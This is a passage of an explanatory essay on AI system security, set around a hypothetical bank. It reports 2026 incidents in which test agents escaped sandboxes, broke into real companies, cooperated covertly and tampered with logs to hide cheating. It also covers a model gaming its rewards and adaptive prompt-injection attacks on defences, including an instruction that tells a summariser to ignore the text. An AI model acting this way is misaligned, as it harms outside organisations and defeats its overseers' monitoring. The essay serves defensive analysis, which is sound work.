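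Comparing logs across accounts can reveal a distillation campaign that no single account would show. The signs include use around the clock, new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, and thousands of variations on one prompt. But honest companies also run automated jobs all night. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told O'Brien that finding distillation in ordinary traffic would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". People who buy transcripts from resellers avoid some of these signs, because the questions came from many genuine users. Logs also contain private text, which the vendor has to protect.

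Reducing the detail in outputs makes each answer less useful to a distiller. Claude now summarises its reasoning, and Anthropic has stopped new accounts from altering the text that precedes that reasoning. According to EconoTimes, the company reported in October that early results showed distillers had 90% to 99% less data to collect. Some customers had to rewrite their software, and the filters could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases.

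Vendors can also give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the US agencies recommend this, including silently switching suspects to weaker models. Three months earlier, Anthropic had apologised for secretly degrading its Fable 5 model's answers to suspected distillers. Researchers had objected that this could corrupt honest evaluations. Willison (2026) quotes the company's admission that invisible safeguards were "the wrong tradeoff", although they had been quicker to build and harder to probe. Anthropic now sends flagged requests to an older model, and users can see the switch. This is much safer for a bank, because the bank can't test a model whose answers may get worse without notice.

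Hiding confidence scores also deprives honest users of useful information. A loan officer who sees only "approved" can't tell that the applicant scored 1.49 against a limit of 1.5 and that the case deserves a second look. Nor does hiding the scores stop membership inference. Researchers have built attacks that use only the model's final answer and measure how much an input must change before that answer changes.

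Rounded scores can still reveal the model's weights. If the bank's website rounded scores to the nearest half point, the rival could enter ten missed payments and no debts, get a score of 5, and work out that the weight for missed payments lies between 0.475 and 0.525. The bank would do better to show exact scores only to its loan officers and give applicants the decision with its main reason. The reason reveals a little about the weights, but US lenders generally have to give one when they refuse a loan.

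## What happens to the larger system when the model fails?

Even if the bank shows exact scores only to its loan officers, an attacker on the bank's network could change them between the model's server and the officers' screens. If the attacker changes an applicant's score from 1.8 to 0.8, the applicant gets his loan. Tests of the model won't reveal the attack, because the attacker hasn't touched the weights, the training data or the application form.

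McGraw and colleagues think this is probably the most common way to attack outputs directly. They add that the attacker can hide easily, because people often use an opaque model's answers without much scrutiny. The bank can catch the change by having the loan system recalculate the score from the two inputs. With a large model, that would take a lot of computation, but the model's server could sign each answer, and the loan system could reject any answer whose signature doesn't match. A signature confirms only that the answer came from the model, so the model's own mistakes would still get through.

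### How one wrong score spreads

Suppose the loan system saves the altered score in the applicant's record as "low risk". The card department reads the record and raises his credit limit, and a year later the bank's mortgage model uses the rating as an input. McGraw and colleagues call this error propagation, and warn that later software may treat a model's guess as an ordinary recorded fact. If an employee discovers the fraud and cancels the loan, that doesn't correct the card limit or the mortgage application. The rating may also end up in the training data for the next loan model.

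The bank can limit the spread by storing the score, the date and the model's version with every rating. Other departments should look up the rating when they need it instead of keeping copies. If the bank later learns that an attacker altered scores between March and May, it can list every decision that relied on them.

Testing a model alone doesn't measure how much its errors harm the system around it. Suppose two loan-approval models each make 50 mistakes per 1,000 applicants, so both are 95% accurate. Refusing a good borrower costs the bank $500 in lost profit, and approving a defaulter costs it $8,000. The first model wrongly refuses 40 people and wrongly approves 10, which costs $100,000. The second wrongly refuses 10 and wrongly approves 40, which costs $325,000.

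Loan officers who trust the model too much may miss altered scores, so the bank could have one of them redo a random 1% of approvals by hand. If an attacker has altered 200 scores, the chance that the sample misses all of them is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Staff may also trust the model too little and abandon it after one conspicuous error, even if it makes fewer mistakes than they do.

### When 99% of alarms are false

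The bank also uses a model to look for intruders on its network. Say it examines 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are hostile, and it flags 99% of the hostile events and 1% of the harmless ones:

true alarms = 0.99 × 100 = 99

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are real. Checking them all at five minutes each would take about 840 hours, or 105 eight-hour shifts, every day. An analyst who closed every alarm unread would be correct about 99% of the time but would miss every attack the detector had found.

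The bank would gain little from catching the one hostile event in 100 that the detector misses. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would help more, because it would reduce false alarms from 9,999 a day to about 100, so about half of all alarms would be real. Engineers can usually do this by making the detector less sensitive, but then it misses more attacks. If it caught only 80 of the 100 hostile events, the analysts would get about 180 alarms a day, which a small team could check. That is probably better for the bank than catching 99 and having to find them among about 10,000 alarms.

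Engineers can also combine several weak signals before they alert anyone. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and how a connection between several alerts exposed an intrusion that July.

A warning can fail to prevent a problem even when someone reads it. Anthropic runs automated checks on its training environments, the practice tasks in which a model earns rewards, to find ones that a model could pass by cheating. The company admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use. It is now making warnings harder to dismiss.

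### Expensive letters and unavailable models

Attackers can also make a model unavailable without breaking into anything. The price of using a hosted language model usually rises with the amount of text it reads and writes. Suppose an ordinary complaint costs the bank one cent to process, the longest one it accepts costs 50 cents, and the daily budget is $200. The budget covers 20,000 ordinary complaints, but an attacker can exhaust it with 400 of the longest ones. The bank then has to stop answering customers or pay more than it planned. It helps to cap the length of complaints and replies and to set a separate budget for each sender, though an attacker may get around the sender budgets by using many addresses.

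A provider can also withdraw a model, or change it so that the same letter gets a different reply. The bank can ask for advance notice. It can also keep a few hundred old letters with acceptable replies, and compare the new model's replies with the old ones before switching.

An organisation may also depend on a model to investigate an attack, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the July intrusion. It wanted to use language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company then ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model itself also kept stolen credentials in the log from leaving its systems. Hugging Face advises others to choose and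 test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

For many jobs, people take over when the model fails. If a bank's assistant drafts 2,000 replies to complaints a day and its staff can write only 300, the bank should decide in advance which complaints staff will answer first.

### Insiders and unrecorded changes

Suppose an employee raises the loan system's limit from 1.5 to 2 on Friday evening, approves a friend who scores 1.8, and restores the limit on Monday. The weights still match their hash, and the training data hasn't changed. If the system doesn't log changes to the limit, nobody can explain the loan, or the loans to other people who applied that weekend.

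McGraw and colleagues warn about changes of this kind, made after a team has finished evaluating a model. One of their examples is a change to the setting that controls how random a language model's output is. They also suggest that poisoning the training data is a good option for an insider who wants to avoid getting caught, because a subtle bias there is hard to spot. A bank should therefore treat settings and data as part of the model. It should give each combination a version number, require a second person to approve changes, and keep the log where the people making the changes can't edit it.

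Honest employees cause similar problems by mistake. Anthropic tries not to train its models on their written reasoning because that might teach them to hide it, but it found that some training runs had done so accidentally. It traced this to several configuration errors. In April 2026, it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month, and during the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks.

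A safeguard can also have a gap that nobody notices. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security commentary, reports that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had overlooked for eleven months. A filter that isn't running raises no alarms, so engineers can mistake the failure for a period with nothing to flag. They can check that the filter is working by regularly sending it a harmless test message that it should flag.

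### Tests that reached real companies

Developers often switch off a model's usual safeguards to measure what it can do. They run these tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had broken into real companies' systems.

OpenAI was testing agents' ability to exploit software flaws. Some of the tasks were impossible, and the agents looked for the answers elsewhere. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the Hugging Face production workers that process datasets, obtained production credentials and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August technical report. They also took over parts of OpenAI's research systems. An unreleased research model did most of this, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).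 OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 of the company's own test runs and reports six in which Claude models broke into three organisations. At one, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another case, a model published a malicious software package on a public index. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials found there to get further into the company's systems.

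Several assumptions about isolation turned out to be wrong:

| Developer | Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents without a direct internet connection can't get out | They got out through a shared service that supplied software packages |
| OpenAI | Agents in separate sandboxes work alone | They left each other messages on the same service |
| Anthropic | The test has no internet access | It did, because Anthropic and the contractor that ran the test had misunderstood each other |
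| Anthropic | The targets are fictional | One made-up company had the same name as a real website |

Greenblatt (2026) puts the number of OpenAI agents in contact at about 1,200 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. He and two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

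OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and getting internet access it wasn't supposed to have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the responders correctly traced it to the test, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The responders may have worried less once they knew the alarm came from a hacking test, where strange activity is normal.

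Anthropic had less warning because it mostly reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests had finished. The office of US Rep. Casar wrote in a letter that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months and that Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. The two victims Anthropic was initially able to reach hadn't noticed either.

Both developers have since changed how they test. OpenAI removed the shared service from its research environment, and now requires virtual machines for risky code and restricts network access at two levels. Anthropic paused the tests that outside partners ran for it. It now asks those partners to check that the sandbox is sealed before every test, confirm that each task has a solution, and state in the prompt what the model may and may not touch. A new classifier blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person.

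People disagree about whether this will be enough. According to Axios, the researchers who investigated the OpenAI incident think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Anthropic's explanation of its own incidents has also changed. In July it said they were closer to an operational failure than a training failure. By the end of August it also blamed the models' willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In a later assessment, it added that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misconduct this serious.

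Another incident supports the later explanation. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Checking for accidental connections would not have prevented that, but it probably would have prevented the three incidents in July, because those models got out through an open connection. Such a check also costs far less than retraining a model.

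METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, The Decoder reports. Anthropic asked METR to review its incidents. METR published a long report on Anthropic on 5 November, but it is about how AI speeds up the company's research and is separate from the investigation of the incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

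A bank's test systems deserve the same attention as its live ones. Engineers often give a test copy of an assistant real customer records to make the test realistic, but protect it with weaker passwords because it is only a test. A mistake would do much less harm if the test copy used invented records and a refund tool that can't reach the real payment system.

### Layers that share a weakness

Anthropic concluded that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Defence in depth means using several different safeguards, so that if one fails another may still stop the attack. Suppose a filter misses 5% of hostile letters, so that 500 out of 10,000 get through. If a second filter also misses 5%, and its mistakes are independent of the first filter's, only 25 get past both. But if both filters use the same language model, the second might miss 400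 of those 500 and add little protection. Engineers should therefore test the second layer on the attacks that got past the first.

The safeguards that failed in Anthropic's tests depended on the same false belief, that the models had no internet access. The configuration was supposed to block access, and the prompt told the models they had none. The prompt made things worse because it led the models to mistake real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic now recommends an instruction such as "You should not access the internet", which still makes sense if the connection is open.

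Monitoring can also share a weakness with the system being monitored. A log is a separate layer of defense only if that system can't change it. Greenblatt reports that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs while covering up their cheating.

McGraw and colleagues point out that safeguards reinforce each other only when they protect against the same thing. Three checks on refunds won't stop the bank's assistant from emailing a customer's record to a stranger. Each safeguard also makes the system more complicated, so a team may do better with fewer safeguards that it understands.

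### Separate compartments

Compartmentalisation limits how far an attacker gets after breaking into one part of a system. McGraw and colleagues compare it to the sealed chambers of a submarine, where a leak floods only one. They warn that drawing components as separate boxes on a diagram doesn't isolate them, and that teams often put a whole machine learning system in one software container with no barriers inside.

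OpenAI had separate sandboxes, but many of them used the same credential for the same package service. Compartments also have to stay separate over time. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the service's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. Wiping the storage between tests would have removed the keys and code.

The bank should give the complaints assistant and the loan model separate servers, storage and credentials, so that an attacker who takes over the assistant through a letter can't change loan scores.

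### Safe ways to fail

Engineers also have to decide what the system does when a model stops working or gives an answer that makes no sense. If a bank's fraud detector breaks down, the bank could block all card payments, which would strand honest customers, or allow them all, which would let fraud through. A compromise is to allow small payments and hold large ones for a person to check. The bank should assume that an attacker may cause the breakdown. If the bank automatically approved loans under $1,000 whenever its loan model was down, anyone who wanted such a loan would have a reason to take the model down.

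McGraw and colleagues recommend that a classifier give no answer when its confidence is low. A bank, for example, could pass borderline loan applications to a loan officer and tell the applicants only that it will write to them.

Simple checks on outputs can catch some failures without any knowledge of their cause. Both weights in the loan model without the backdoor are positive, and neither missed payments nor debts can be negative, so no score should be below zero. The backdoored model, which subtracted 3 for a secret phrase, gave one applicant a score of −1.2. A rule that sends negative scores to an officer would have caught this case. But it would miss a worse borrower with five missed payments and debts at 60% of income, whose score the phrase would lower from 3.7 to 0.7.

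Restoring an earlier model is often easier than dealing with the effects of what the failed model did. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs that a model was gaming its rewards during training, so it discarded three days of training and continued from an earlier copy. Nothing the model had done in those three days affected customers. But a bank that restores last month's loan model still has to deal with the loans it has paid out since then.

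Restoring a service can recreate the conditions for another attack. OpenAI's package service failed on 4 July under heavy use by agents, and responders then discovered that agents had taken it over. They rebuilt it with the known weaknesses blocked and brought it back online early on 6 July. Less than two days later, agents had again used it to reach the internet. At that time, the leaders of the incident response hadn't realized that the agents were cooperating.

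OpenAI now expects its staff to pause a test if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, though it is easier to catch an incident after studying it. The 30-minute rule is sensible when alarms are rare and usually right. With a detector like the bank's, which raises 9,999 false alarms a day, the rule would keep the system switched off.

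## Can tests show that a model is secure?

OpenAI's 30-minute rule takes effect only after an alarm. Developers test a model before anyone uses it so that they can find weaknesses earlier, but these tests can miss a lot. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of the break-ins the company disclosed in July 2026.

### Average accuracy and the worst letter

Suppose the bank tests its complaints assistant on 10,000 old letters, and the assistant mishandles 20. All 20 mention an agreement with a branch manager, which the model treats as permission to propose a refund. Honest customers rarely mention such agreements, so the fault hardly affects the average. An attacker who discovers the fault will mention such an agreement in every letter.

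average failure rate = 20 / 10,000 = 0.2%

attacker's success rate = failure rate on the best letter he can find = 100%

The average test result predicts how the assistant will do on letters like the ones in the test. But an attacker writes his own letters, so the bank needs to know how the assistant will do on the worst letter he could write.

Testing with hostile letters is better, but a collection of old attacks contains only known tricks, and the people who built the defence have usually seen them. A filter could pass by recognising only those letters. An adaptive attacker finds out how the defence works, tries an attack and changes it based on the result.

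### Image defences that only looked strong

In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences against altered photographs, from papers that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. Seven of the defences made the gradient useless to an attacker, often by accident. The researchers broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

The loan model shows how a hidden gradient can mislead a tester. Suppose the bank rounds every score to the nearest half point before comparing it with the limit of 1.5. An applicant who scores 1.8 gets 2.0. If he pays off debts worth 1% of his income, his score falls to 1.78, which still rounds to 2.0. A testing program that tries such small changes detects no effect and reports that the model is robust. An attacker who ignores the rounding can see from the formula that lower debts reduce the score. He pays off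 3% of his income, which brings his score to 1.74. That rounds to 1.5, and he gets the loan. Without the rounding he would have had to pay off 15%, so the rounding makes the model easier to attack even though it improves the test result.

In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more defences. Most of the developers had read the earlier warnings and tried adaptive attacks on their own defences, but they had not tried hard enough or had chosen the wrong attacks.

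### Twelve language-model defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same mistake in defences for language models. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of them had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The team used four kinds of attacker:

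- Gradient methods, which they tried on only one defence because these methods are still unreliable on text.
- Reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model earns a reward when it succeeds and training adjusts its weights.
- Search, in which a language model keeps rewriting the most promising attempts.
- People, more than 500 of them, in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The table gives the highest success rate that the automated attackers reached against each defence.

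| Defence | How it works | Attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Search | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective instruction found by optimisation | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
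| StruQ | Trains the model on known attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter what the model reads | Search | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters what the model reads | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Reinforcement learning | Every case |
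| MELON | Runs the agent again on a different task and compares its actions | Search | 95% |

The tests differed, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences. Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark had success rates as low as 1% against the first two defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. PromptGuard had also appeared effective in the PIPETTE study, but only against a single attack.

Many of the successful texts contained no obvious command. They described the harmful step as a company procedure that had to come first, so a filter had little to recognise. Against MELON, whose second run only requests a summary, the search found a text with an instruction for any program writing a summary to ignore that text. Finding it required knowledge of how MELON works. Without that knowledge, the attack success rate was 76%.

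The search method succeeded in 69% of cases on a selected set of tests, while at least one human competitor succeeded in every case. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that Qiusi Zhan and colleagues, in an earlier study, broke eight defences against injected text, each more than half the time.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken. They left the question of how much computing power an attack needs for later work. Their reinforcement learning attack made 160 tries at each test case (32 sessions of five). Their search attack also used the filters' confidence scores, which an outsider normally would not have. A 95% success rate therefore doesn't mean that 95% of a real attacker's attempts would succeed. But the extra access can't explain away the results, since the competitors succeeded with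 only limited information about the defences.

### Did anything hold in 2026?

*RAISED* (2026), which describes a way to train agents against injection, reports an attempt to follow this advice. The researchers ran an attacking program that learns from its successes, but against most set-ups it never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. They did not count this in their favour, because a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness". Other researchers would do well to treat failed runs the same way.

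*MINE* (2026) describes a filter and an attack designed with full knowledge of that filter. The attack plants instructions at both ends of a document, and it succeeded 4.76% of the time on one set of documents and 23.20% on a harder one. The same team designed both the filter and the attack, so someone outside the team may find a stronger attack.

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an attacking agent tried to make a model reveal planted secrets, revising its methods over hundreds of rounds against nine defence set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only ordinary software that checked each answer before the user saw it held, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This supports the case for controls outside the model, but the task suits such a check unusually well because the developer knows exactly which secrets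 to look for. A bank can't list in advance every sentence that would reveal something about a customer, so the same check would be harder to build there.

Designs that separate instructions from data, such as CaMeL, may also do better than filters and training. In June 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* proposed testing CaMeL and Progent with an attacker who knows their policies. According to the paper, nobody yet knew whether they would withstand a strong attack of this kind.

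By autumn 2026 the best models rarely failed the older tests. Fewer than 1% of the attacks that people had devised in a public competition succeeded against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind asked whether this meant the problem was solved. They wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent does a job for a user, such as booking a tutor, and then reads a planted text. The attackers had to make the agent call an unrelated tool, such as one that records a patient's vital signs, with almost exactly the right details.

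Teams of agents carried out each attack, sharing notes and seeing the best attempts so far. A near miss earned partial credit, so the agents could tell when they were getting closer. Even the most robust models were vulnerable to the strongest attackers, and every model became much less resistant as the attackers became more capable. Open models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 had very low resistance, despite scoring high on ordinary tests of ability.

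The goals in these scenarios were mostly harmless, and Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections outside the Gemini models. A model might follow a pointless instruction and still refuse a dangerous one, so the results don't show how often Gemini would give away a user's data. They do show that a score under 1% on old attacks does little to predict how a model will do against new ones.

### No successes in 300 attempts

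Suppose testers send the bank's assistant 300 hostile letters and none succeeds. If each letter has the same chance p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of 300 failures is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

A model with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 4.9% chance of passing 300 tests without a failure, and a model with a rate of 0.5% has about a 22% chance. A perfect result would therefore be surprising if the true rate were much above 1%, but not if it were 0.5%. After such a result, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When no test fails, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately this limit.

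An attacker who makes 100 independent tries, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The chance is about the same for 200 tries at 0.5%. So a system can pass all 300 tests and still be one that an attacker would probably break within 100 tries. If the bank wants no more than a 5% chance that any of 100 tries succeeds, the success rate per try has to be below about 0.05%, and establishing that would take about 5,800 tests without a single successful attack.

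By the same rule, the 15,000 failed attacks on the output check would put its failure rate below 0.02%. But all these figures assume that the attempts were independent, which is doubtful. The 300 letters might be 30 rewordings of each of ten tricks. If the wording makes no difference, the bank has run only ten tests, and ten failed attacks are compatible with an attack success rate of up to 26%.

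The attacker's tries are not independent either. Someone who learns from each failure, or shares notes as the DeepMind agents did, has a better chance on the hundredth try than on the first, so 63% may be too low. It may also be too high. If the 1% is an average over 100 banks, and the attack always works on one bank and never on the other 99, then 100 tries against any of those 99 will all fail.

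A larger sample solves none of this, because the calculation describes letters like those the testers chose to send. The attacker chooses from a different collection, and nobody knows what is in it. As Nasr and colleagues write, the most a good evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

### Why there is no security meter

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning criticizes benchmarks more broadly in *No Security Meter for AI*. Developers publish the questions, later models train on them, and scores rise without any gain in ability. The institute cites research from the University of California, Berkeley, in which programs got near-perfect scores on eight prominent agent benchmarks without completing a single task. It says today's security benchmarks create an appearance of security without showing that a model is secure.

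Researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and several universities examined more than 440 benchmarks and found that most relied on vague definitions, according to Quinn's *Security Experts Uncover Major Flaws in Hundreds of AI Benchmarks*. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BenchRisk* rates how reliable benchmarks are and lists 57 ways they can fail.

The institute's deeper objection is that security is a property of a whole system, and better questions would not answer it. The same language model is fairly safe when it drafts letters for an employee to read and dangerous when it can pay refunds, yet its benchmark score would be the same in both cases. This seems the strongest part of the argument. A bank that compares two models by their security scores may spend weeks on a difference that matters less than whether it lets the model pay refunds.

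The institute compares the present state of AI security to that of software security in 1998. Since then, software engineers have added code analysis and design reviews and begun to measure what organisations do. The institute expects similar steps to work for AI, though it doubts that they will ever produce a security meter. Meanwhile, it recommends good assurance processes, meaning routine checks on how a team builds and runs a system, and "cleaning up our WHAT piles".

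The institute's newsletter does not define that phrase, but it most likely refers to training data. A programmer tells a computer how to do a job, whereas a learning system gets examples of what the result should be. McGraw (2022), in *Training the Data Elephant in the AI Room*, writes that the "machine" in machine learning is built directly from data. If the phrase does mean training data, the advice is to find out what the data contains and remove what should not be there. For the bank, that would include the records with swapped labels, which no list of hostile letters would reveal.

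### What red teams and benchmarks are good for

Testing is still useful. A red team that gets one letter past the assistant has found a fault that the bank can reproduce and fix, and the bank doesn't need statistics to know the fault is real. Participants in the 2025 competition produced 265 working attacks on Spotlighting alone, and knowing about them helped anyone who had planned to rely on it.

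A fixed set of attacks is also useful for comparing two versions of the same system. Suppose the assistant resists all 300 hostile letters in March, the vendor changes the model in April, and 12 of the letters now succeed. The bank still doesn't know how well the assistant would resist a new attacker, but it knows that the assistant got worse at resisting these letters. The bank should keep them private, because a vendor that trains the model on them could bring back the perfect score while leaving the assistant just as vulnerable to other attacks.

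The results of red teaming depend heavily on who does it and how long they have. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days with a new model instead of weeks, and that large security benchmarks are becoming too expensive to run. A result such as "no successful attacks" means little without the number of tries, the hours spent, what the testers knew about the defences, and whether they could change their approach after a failure. The bank should ask a vendor for all four. It should also ask who or what judged whether each attack succeeded. Models often score these tests and can be fooled, so Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand.

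### Counting what organisations do

The best-known process measure in software security is the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM). In *The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)*, McGraw, Chess and Migues describe how they built the first version, released in 2009, by recording what nine large companies did in their security programmes. Other companies could then compare themselves with the results. Later editions covered many more organisations, and the security company Black Duck now runs the study.

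For machine learning, such a study might record whether a team knows where its training data came from, reviews designs before training and can restore an earlier model. These questions have definite answers, and a team can't improve its answers by memorising a test. But a team can do all these things badly. If the study records only whether design reviews take place, a ten-minute review that changes nothing still counts.

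BSIMM also doesn't claim that its practices work. McGraw writes in *BSIMM* that it is neither a how-to guide nor a prescription for everyone, and his InformIT column *Cargo Cult Computer Security* calls it a descriptive model. A count of security practices doesn't by itself show that they prevent breaches.

To find out whether a security practice reduces breaches, researchers would have to follow many organisations for years and compare those that adopted it with similar ones that did not. Even this comparison could mislead, because large companies tend to have more security practices and also attract more attackers. A company that improves its monitoring will also discover breaches it used to miss, so its record may look worse. The drops in Microsoft's reported vulnerabilities are encouraging, but they don't measure breaches.

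AI has no equivalent of BSIMM yet. On the Silver Bullet Security Podcast, McGraw and the security executive Phil Venables discussed when one might appear. A team that adopts these practices is relying on the reasoning behind them, which is often good, as with keeping old versions of a dataset, but isn't evidence about breach rates.

### Vassilev's proof

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, tries to prove mathematically that testing can never be finished. NIST, where he works, announced the result in June 2026, claiming that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every hostile prompt. A guardrail here is any rule, filter or control that enforces a policy on what the system may do.

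The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. It concerns the statement that every program that outputs a particular forbidden prompt is longer than n bits.

1. There is no end to the forbidden prompts, since anyone can lengthen one by adding a harmless sentence. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
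2. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of the statement for some prompt. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt with a valid proof.
3. That program needs to contain the number n and a fixed amount of code. If n is a million, writing it down takes about 20 bits, so the whole program can be far shorter than a million bits.
4. A short program would then have output a prompt that no short program can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify any such proof once n is large enough.

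The argument shows that no checker can prove every true statement about forbidden prompts. Vassilev concludes that some hostile prompts will therefore evade any policy, but this step is much weaker. The unprovable statement is about the length of programs, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that outputs it. He also defines forbidden prompts as those the policy blocks, so the proof concerns prompts that are already blocked. Finally, the proof doesn't require that the system remain useful. A convincing impossibility proof would have to, because a policy of refusing everything stops every attack.

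Vassilev's practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem, because the experiments of 2025 and 2026 support it. NIST summarises it as constant red teaming, continual guardrail updates, and preparation to limit damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. He aims to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

The bank can use this to estimate whether an attack would be profitable. Suppose the assistant can pay refunds by itself, each attempt costs an attacker 5 cents, and one in 1,000 succeeds. The attacker spends $50 on average to find a letter that works. If the refund limit is $200, he profits from the first refund. If the limit is $40, he loses $10 on the first refund but can send the same letter again for 5 cents. The second refund puts him ahead, so the bank has to find and block the letter before then.

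## What do the published checklists and laws ask for?

A bank that wants more detail than Vassilev's one-sentence advice can choose from hundreds of pages of guidance by governments, standards bodies and volunteers. Most of this guidance is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding and will cover the bank's loan model if it lends to people in the EU.

### Attacks, outcomes and requirements

The documents differ mainly in what they list. NIST's AI 100-2 catalogues attacks and countermeasures. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote the current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations*, to give other standards a common terminology. ATLAS, from the US research organisation MITRE, lists the steps attackers take, with case studies of real attacks and researchers' demonstrations. OWASP, a volunteer software security community, publishes a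 long guide called the AI Exchange and several top-ten lists.

NIST's Cyber AI Profile lists outcomes that an organisation should achieve, such as understanding its legal obligations. NIST is also writing "control overlays" for AI systems, which will adapt SP 800-53, the catalogue of safeguards that US federal agencies must use. The UK government's code of practice lists what developers and operators should do, and the standards body ETSI has turned it into a European standard, EN 304 223.

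| Document | Audience | What it lists | Life-cycle coverage | Ranks risks? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | People who design, run, evaluate or govern AI systems | Attacks and countermeasures | Training and use | No | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Security analysts and red teams | Attackers' techniques | The stages of an attack, from research to damage | No | No |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Developers and security staff | Threats and safeguards | Development and use | No | No |
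| OWASP top-ten lists | Developers | Ten risks for one kind of system | Mostly use, with some training and supply | Yes | No |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile (draft) | Any organisation that builds, uses or faces AI | 106 outcomes | A security programme, from policy to recovery | Ranks outcomes from 1 to 3 | No |
| NIST control overlays (unfinished) | Organisations with a security programme | Safeguards | Training, deployment and maintenance | No | No |
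| UK code and ETSI EN 304 223 | Developers, operators and those who control data | 13 principles, with 72 provisions in the ETSI version | Design to disposal | No | No, unless a contract requires it |

Megas and colleagues call the Profile's ranking a "subjective exercise" and expect organisations to change it. For example, keeping track of legal requirements has priority 3 for securing AI systems but priority 1 for using AI in cyber defence, partly because a model can help with compliance work. A bank whose loan model is about to come under EU law might reasonably change the 3 to a 1.

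### Which versions are current

The final edition of NIST AI 100-2 dates from March 2025, and NIST's November 2026 draft has not yet replaced it. According to slides by Vassilev, the 2025 edition added material on agents and supply chains, and an index for citing individual attacks in other documents. OWASP's list for language model applications has a 2025 edition, and a separate list for agents followed in December 2025. MITRE and OWASP revise ATLAS and the AI Exchange frequently, so a team that uses either should note the date of the version it used.

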